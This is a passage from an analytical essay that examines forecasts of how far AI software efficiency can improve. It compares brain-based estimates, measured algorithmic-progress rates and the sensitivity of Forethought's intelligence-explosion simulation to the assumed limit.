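Older evidence is consistent with this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites Dorner's 2021 study of reinforcement learning in Atari games and simulated physics tasks. The amount of experience the best agents needed fell by half every 5 to 18 months, so their efficiency improved by a factor of 1.6 to 5.3 a year. For language models, the 2024 analysis attributed more of the improvement to efficient use of data than of parameters, but it couldn't distinguish better learning from better training text.

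Slowrun, a contest organised by Q Labs, tests data efficiency directly by limiting entrants' training data to 100 million tokens but not limiting their compute. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, 2026) reported a tenfold saving in data within a few weeks. An ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each did as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens. The 12.9-fold saving that Mandal and colleagues reported in June comes from the same setting. Measured by average accuracy on three sets of questions instead of loss, the saving was about 16-fold.

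Such savings are less certain for the much larger datasets that leading developers use. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with more text and fitted a curve to each method's results. The curves had similar shapes, which suggests that the proportional saving stays about the same as the amount of text grows, though the researchers describe the fits as noisy.

The claim that sample efficiency has hardly improved is therefore too strong for small models, where researchers made large gains soon after they started competing to improve it. Patel could still be right about leading models. Slowrun entries use far more computation than ordinary training, and a company short of chips rather than text has little reason to use extra computation to save text.

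### How many years of progress the claimed headroom represents

The table shows how long 4 and 12 OOMs of progress would take at each yearly rate. Four OOMs is the gap between the brain and Forethought's hypothetical system, and 12 is within Forethought's range of 6 to 16 OOMs for the total headroom.

| Gain per year | Basis | Years per OOM | Years for 4 OOMs | Years for 12 OOMs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
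| 1.6 times | NanoGPT speedrun | 4.9 | 20 | 59 |
| 3 times | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 25 |
| 6 times | Combined benchmarks | 1.3 | 5.1 | 15 |
| 16 times | Catch-up, median | 0.8 | 3.3 | 10 |

Davidson and Houlden mention a gain of about 2 orders of magnitude in three years at GPT-2's level of performance, or a factor of about 4.6 a year. At that rate, covering 4 orders of magnitude would take 6 years and covering 12 would take 18. They know of no example of a much larger gain.

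The other sources don't offer a clear one either. By 2019, training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less compute. The LessWrong post puts the gain at GPT-2's level, including the effect of better data, at roughly 300 times, or 2.5 OOMs, but over seven years rather than three. The 2024 analysis extrapolates to a total of 22,000 times since 2014 but says that no gain of even 10,000 times appears in its data. MIRI's steepest line falls 30,000-fold a year but covers less than seven months, so the total fall is only about 2.5 OOMs. Multiplying each of MIRI's other slopes by the time it covers gives at most about 3 OOMs.

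So even the 4 OOMs between the hypothetical system and the brain would be a larger gain than anyone has directly observed at one level of performance. This doesn't show that larger gains are impossible, because language models have existed in their present form for less than a decade, and few people keep trying to match an old model with less compute once better ones are available.

Hardware and research effort also grew quickly during the years in the table. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models rose 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, training compute would grow by about 5 OOMs over the 8.4 years that 4 OOMs of algorithmic progress would take at the threefold rate. On fixed hardware, progress could be slower for lack of large experiments, or faster if AI systems did much more of the research, which is what forecasts of a software intelligence explosion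 try to model.

We can't infer from these rates how far away the limit is. If training becomes three times more efficient every year until it reaches a limit, the first five years look the same whether the limit is 3 OOMs away or 12. Progress might instead slow gradually as it nears the limit, so the lack of an obvious slowdown is weak evidence that the limit isn't very close. But rapid growth in spending could have hidden a slowdown by paying for more researchers and experiments.

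The trend is an even poorer guide if most progress comes from a few inventions. We can't use an average over a decade that included the transformer to predict whether or when another invention of that size will arrive. According to the LessWrong post, speedrun improvements should eventually level off, as records for solving a Rubik's cube do, but several more orders of magnitude could be possible first, especially if entrants could make bigger changes to the network's design.

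## Forecasts that use the brain to set total software gains

The record of past progress shows how fast software has improved but not how much further it can improve, so several forecasters use the brain to estimate the remaining gains. Some use it to estimate how much computation a human-level AI will need. Others treat it as a point on the way to the limit of what software can do.

### The brain as a training requirement

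Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as big an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Her lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's total computation by a thousand to allow for less efficient algorithms, which gives 10^27 FLOP. Her evolution anchor counts the computation that animal nervous systems did over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most of the weight to estimates between these two, which use the brain's speed to set the size of the network and machine-learning results to set how long to train it.

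Better software lowers these requirements over time. Cotra capped how far each requirement could fall, allowing larger falls for those that started higher. She was forecasting when somebody could afford a training run that met a requirement, so any software progress after that date didn't affect her forecast. Her caps are therefore not estimates of the limit on all software progress.

Tom Davidson extended this approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. His median estimate was that training an AI able to do all cognitive work would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Two years later, he and Tom Houlden assumed that training their hypothetical AI researcher would take only 10^28 FLOP. If both figures described the same system, software would have to improve by 8 OOMs between 2020 and the training of that system, which would take about 17 years at a threefold gain per year. The two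 systems differ somewhat, since AI research is only one kind of cognitive work, but on these figures the brain is 12 OOMs more efficient than 2020 algorithms and 4 OOMs more efficient than the hypothetical system. Forecasts that count software gains only from the moment of automation therefore leave out the gains made before it.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the brain has been a fairly good guide to when AI will reach human level. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI for the late 2020s. Hans Moravec had predicted 2010, but in 1999 he changed his date to 2040. Even if the late 2020s prediction is right, it would show only that the brain's computation was useful for predicting when AI would catch up with people, not how far software could improve afterwards.

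### The brain as part of a limit

In a March 2025 note, Forethought tried to estimate how far AI software could improve. It assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2, which put GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP, 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above the brain. It then added 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements beyond the brain, which gave a range of 9 to 15, and used the midpoint, 12. Software would therefore supply about half of the 23 OOMs by which Forethought thinks AI could improve using energy captured on Earth. The rest would come from better chips and from making more of them.

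OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. There seems to be no published estimate of its training compute, so the assumed 10^29 FLOP can't be checked directly, but it looks high. It is 200 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, and 77 times the informal guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5. If Astra's training also took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the gap to the brain would be 3.1 OOMs, and the note's total would fall from 12 OOMs to about 10. The true gap would be larger if Astra is less capable than a human expert, because matching the expert with the same methods would take more training than Astra had.

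*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a gap of 5 OOMs, or a 100,000-fold human advantage. If the brain's figure is 10^24 FLOP, that ratio implies a training run of 10^29 FLOP, the same as the note's GPT-6, so the two estimates of the gap probably aren't independent. The paper estimates that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2. Closing a 5-OOM gap would therefore be roughly as big a step as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, provided that equal proportional increases in effective compute keep bringing equal gains.

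In August 2025, Forethought replaced GPT-6 with the hypothetical system trained on 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest AI company could manage by the end of the decade. Davidson and Houlden also allowed for error in both the training run and the brain's computation, which widened the 4-OOM gap to a range of 2 to 6. Adding the same 4 to 10 OOMs for gains beyond the brain gives a total of 6 to 16. A variant of their model that starts from the AI of 2025 adds 3 OOMs for progress before automation, for a total of 9 to 19.

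Adding the two low ends and the two high ends overstates the spread of the total. If the two parts are independent and every value in each range is equally likely, 90% of the totals fall between 7.5 and 14.5 OOMs. Under the same assumptions, the part beyond the brain, which rests on interviews and guesses, accounts for 69% of the variance, and the part that rests on neuroscience accounts for the rest.

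### Limits that don't come from the brain

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, an interactive forecast from 2023, includes an "algorithmic progress limit", the largest factor by which better algorithms could ever multiply performance relative to 2023. Its default value comes from an internal poll. The published distribution has a median of 5.2 orders of magnitude and an 80% range of 2.2 to 12. The model uses the Chinchilla formula to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI, so neither the limit nor this estimate is based on the brain.

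The people polled expected much less room than Forethought does. Their distribution gives an 80% chance that the limit is less than 9 OOMs above the algorithms of 2023, while the lowest value Forethought considers is 9 OOMs above those of 2025. Part of the difference may arise because Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the computation needed for a given level of performance, and Forethought also expects less room for that kind of gain. But the Direct Approach model also uses this gain to forecast new capabilities, so it applies the same limit to them.

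In the AI Futures Model too, progress levels off at "the limits of intelligence" once AI does all the research. These include a limit on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The limits usually slow the rise to superintelligence only somewhat. AI Futures Project considers benchmark trends better evidence than the brain about how much computation human-level AI needs, and extrapolates METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete.

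In this model, AI Futures Project still measures AI against humans, comparing the best researchers with typical ones and estimating how fast AI moves through the human range. If only research taste improved after automation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. Whether they speed up or slow down depends on how quickly taste improves and how quickly good ideas run out, and both effects appear long before AI gets near a limit.

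METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) builds on the same approach. In most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035 (3 to 7 OOMs). The top of that range is above the median limit in the Epoch poll, although the poll counted from 2023. Anyone who trusts the poll would have to cap the gains in the simulations that exceed its limit.

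The table puts the limits side by side. A dash means that the forecast doesn't divide its limit at the brain.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Room up to the brain | Room beyond the brain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2020 | The brain and evolution set training requirements | – | – | A separate cap for each anchor |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | Internal poll, counting from 2023 | – | – | Median 5.2 OOMs, 80% range 2.2 to 12 |
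| Forethought, March 2025 | GPT-6 takes 10^29 FLOP | 5 OOMs | 4 to 10 OOMs | 9 to 15 OOMs, midpoint 12 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | People need 100,000 times less computation | 5 OOMs | "Far beyond" 1 OOM | More than 6 OOMs |
| Forethought, August 2025 | The first automated AI researcher takes 10^28 FLOP | 2 to 6 OOMs | 4 to 10 OOMs | 6 to 16 OOMs |
| Forethought, starting from 2025 | 3 OOMs of progress before automation | – | – | 9 to 19 OOMs |
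| AI Futures Model | Benchmark trends set the training requirement | – | – | Limits on intelligence, including research taste |

The starting points differ, so the totals don't compare directly. Forethought's two August rows describe the same limit from different dates.

### What the limit does in Forethought's simulation

In Forethought's simulation, progress speeds up only until r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, falls to 1. On its straight-line path from a starting value, r0, to zero at the limit, r passes 1 after this fraction of the distance, measured in OOMs:

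1 − 1/r0

The fraction is about 17% at the median r0 of 1.2, and 72% at 3.6, the highest value Forethought considers. If r starts at 1 or below, progress never accelerates, wherever the limit is. Forethought draws r0 from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so r starts at 1 or below in about 42% of cases.

The limit also affects how fast progress becomes. Each time software doubles, the speed of progress doubles p × (1 − 1/r) times, where p measures how much adding researchers in parallel helps and has a median of 0.3. The next table uses these formulas and counts each OOM as four doublings of software, as the paper does. It gives peak speed as a multiple of the speed just after automation.

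| Distance to the limit | Acceleration lasts, r0 = 1.2 | Peak speed, r0 = 1.2 | Acceleration lasts, r0 = 3.6 | Peak speed, r0 = 3.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 OOMs | 1.0 OOM | 1.1 times | 4.3 OOMs | 7 times |
| 11 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs | 1.2 times | 7.9 OOMs | 31 times |
| 16 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 1.2 times | 11.6 OOMs | 140 times |

The distance to the limit, and therefore the brain estimate, matters a lot only if r's starting value, r0, is well above 1. Moving the limit from 6 to 16 OOMs barely changes the peak speed when r0 is 1.2, but raises it about 20-fold when r0 is 3.6. A high r0 with the nearest limit also gives a longer acceleration than the median r0 with the furthest limit.

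Davidson ran a similar test after a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's paper questioned the upper limit. He raised the top of the range for gains beyond the brain from 10 OOMs to 16, which mostly made extreme outcomes more likely. The chance of three years' worth of AI progress within one year didn't change much. The chance of ten years' worth in a year rose from about 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of fifteen years' worth in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

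These results also depend on the assumption that returns fall in a straight line. Forethought says returns might instead stay near their starting value until software is within an OOM of the limit. If r stayed at 1.2 until then, each doubling of software would raise the speed by 0.05 doublings. Progress would reach 2, 4 or 8 times its initial speed for limits of 6, 11 or 16 OOMs, so the limit would matter even in the median case.

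The Direct Approach model treats its limit in roughly this way. Under its formula, algorithms still improve at about 95% of their normal rate when they are one order of magnitude short of the limit, and progress slows sharply only after that. There is no evidence for either model's curve, because nobody has observed software approaching a limit.

Forethought also converts loosely between units. It treats one OOM as a year of progress and a year as four doublings, but one OOM is only 3.3 doublings. An 11-OOM limit therefore becomes 44 doublings, which is about 13 OOMs. This rounding shifts the limit as much as a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation would.

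A second difficulty is that the simulation measures software by the number of copies it is worth, and elsewhere the paper counts one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of copies. By that rule, 11 OOMs would be 73 doublings, and the peak speeds in the middle row would be 1.3 and 280 times. The choice of units does not change the fraction 1 − 1/r0 or the finding that the limit has little effect on acceleration when r starts near 1.

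### Moving the brain estimate by 2 OOMs

Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed extends 2 OOMs either side of 10^15 FLOP/s. With the midpoint of 7 OOMs for improvements beyond the brain, the total is 9 OOMs if the brain does 100 times more computation than the central estimate, and 13 if it does 100 times less. If r0 stays at 1.2, a 2-OOM change in the total moves the end of the acceleration by only a third of an OOM.

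But the limit also affects the value of r at the start of the simulation. Forethought estimated r at 1.7 for present-day software, then lowered it to 1.2 to account for 3 OOMs of progress before the hypothetical system arrives. This adjustment assumes that software is about 10 OOMs from the limit, so that r falls by 0.17 with every OOM. If the limit were nearer, r would fall faster and be lower when the simulation starts.

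The table moves that 10-OOM figure by the same 2 OOMs as the brain estimate and recalculates r0.

| Brain's lifetime computation | Gap to the 10^28 FLOP system | Total distance | Acceleration lasts, r0 fixed at 1.2 | Recalculated r0 | Acceleration lasts, recalculated r0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 OOMs | 9 OOMs | 1.5 OOMs | 1.06 | 0.5 OOMs |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 1.8 OOMs | 1.19 | 1.8 OOMs |
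| 10^22 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 13 OOMs | 2.2 OOMs | 1.28 | 2.8 OOMs |

When r0 is recalculated, the accelerating phase is more than five times as long in the bottom row of the table as in the top row. If the limit were less than 7.3 OOMs from present-day software, r would fall below 1 before automation, and the median case would have no acceleration. The recalculation is easy to overlook, but it makes the brain estimate matter more than the first calculation suggests.

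The adjustment is also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. It assumes that 2025 AI is 10 OOMs from the limit, but the median case of the variant that starts from 2025 assumes 14. With 14, r0 would be 1.34, and the acceleration would last 2.8 OOMs even with the usual estimate for the brain.

Changing the estimate of the brain's speed also breaks Forethought's assumption that the hypothetical system does as much useful research per FLOP as a brain. The chips in its example can do the work of a million experts only if a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s. If a brain does 10^17, the same chips would support only 10,000, so the system would have to be 100 times as efficient as a brain at runtime to fit Forethought's definition. At two doublings of copies for one doubling of training efficiency, that advantage is equivalent to another OOM of training efficiency, and the gap would shrink from 4 OOMs to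 1 instead of 2. If a brain does only 10^13 FLOP/s, the gap would grow to 7 by the same reasoning, so a 2-OOM error in the brain's speed could mean a 3-OOM error in the gap.

### The forecasters' own doubts, and a forecast of one OOM

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they are especially uncertain about the distance to the limit. Forethought labels the March note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions.

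A LessWrong commenter still worried that readers would mistake 40 pages of formal modelling for strong evidence. In reply, Davidson removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it forecasts. He also argued that the gap between the hypothetical system and the brain is real evidence, because a much bigger or smaller gap ought to change people's views about how long an intelligence explosion would last. The calculations above partly support him. A different gap would change the forecast a great deal if r starts high or if r0 itself depends on the limit, but very little if r0 is fixed near 1.

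Another commenter objected that an elaborate process can't be more accurate than its worst input. Davidson answered that writing the model down shows what his guesses imply and lets others try their own. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't make his guess about the limit more accurate.

According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress, and they don't base that figure on the brain. Forethought itself predicts at least several OOMs, although in its median case progress accelerates for only the first 1.8 OOMs.

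The two views are closer than their totals suggest. Someone could accept the brain estimate, and everything Forethought adds to it to put the limit 11 OOMs away, and still expect the acceleration to last only one OOM. Forethought's own model gives exactly that result if r starts at 1.1 instead of 1.2.
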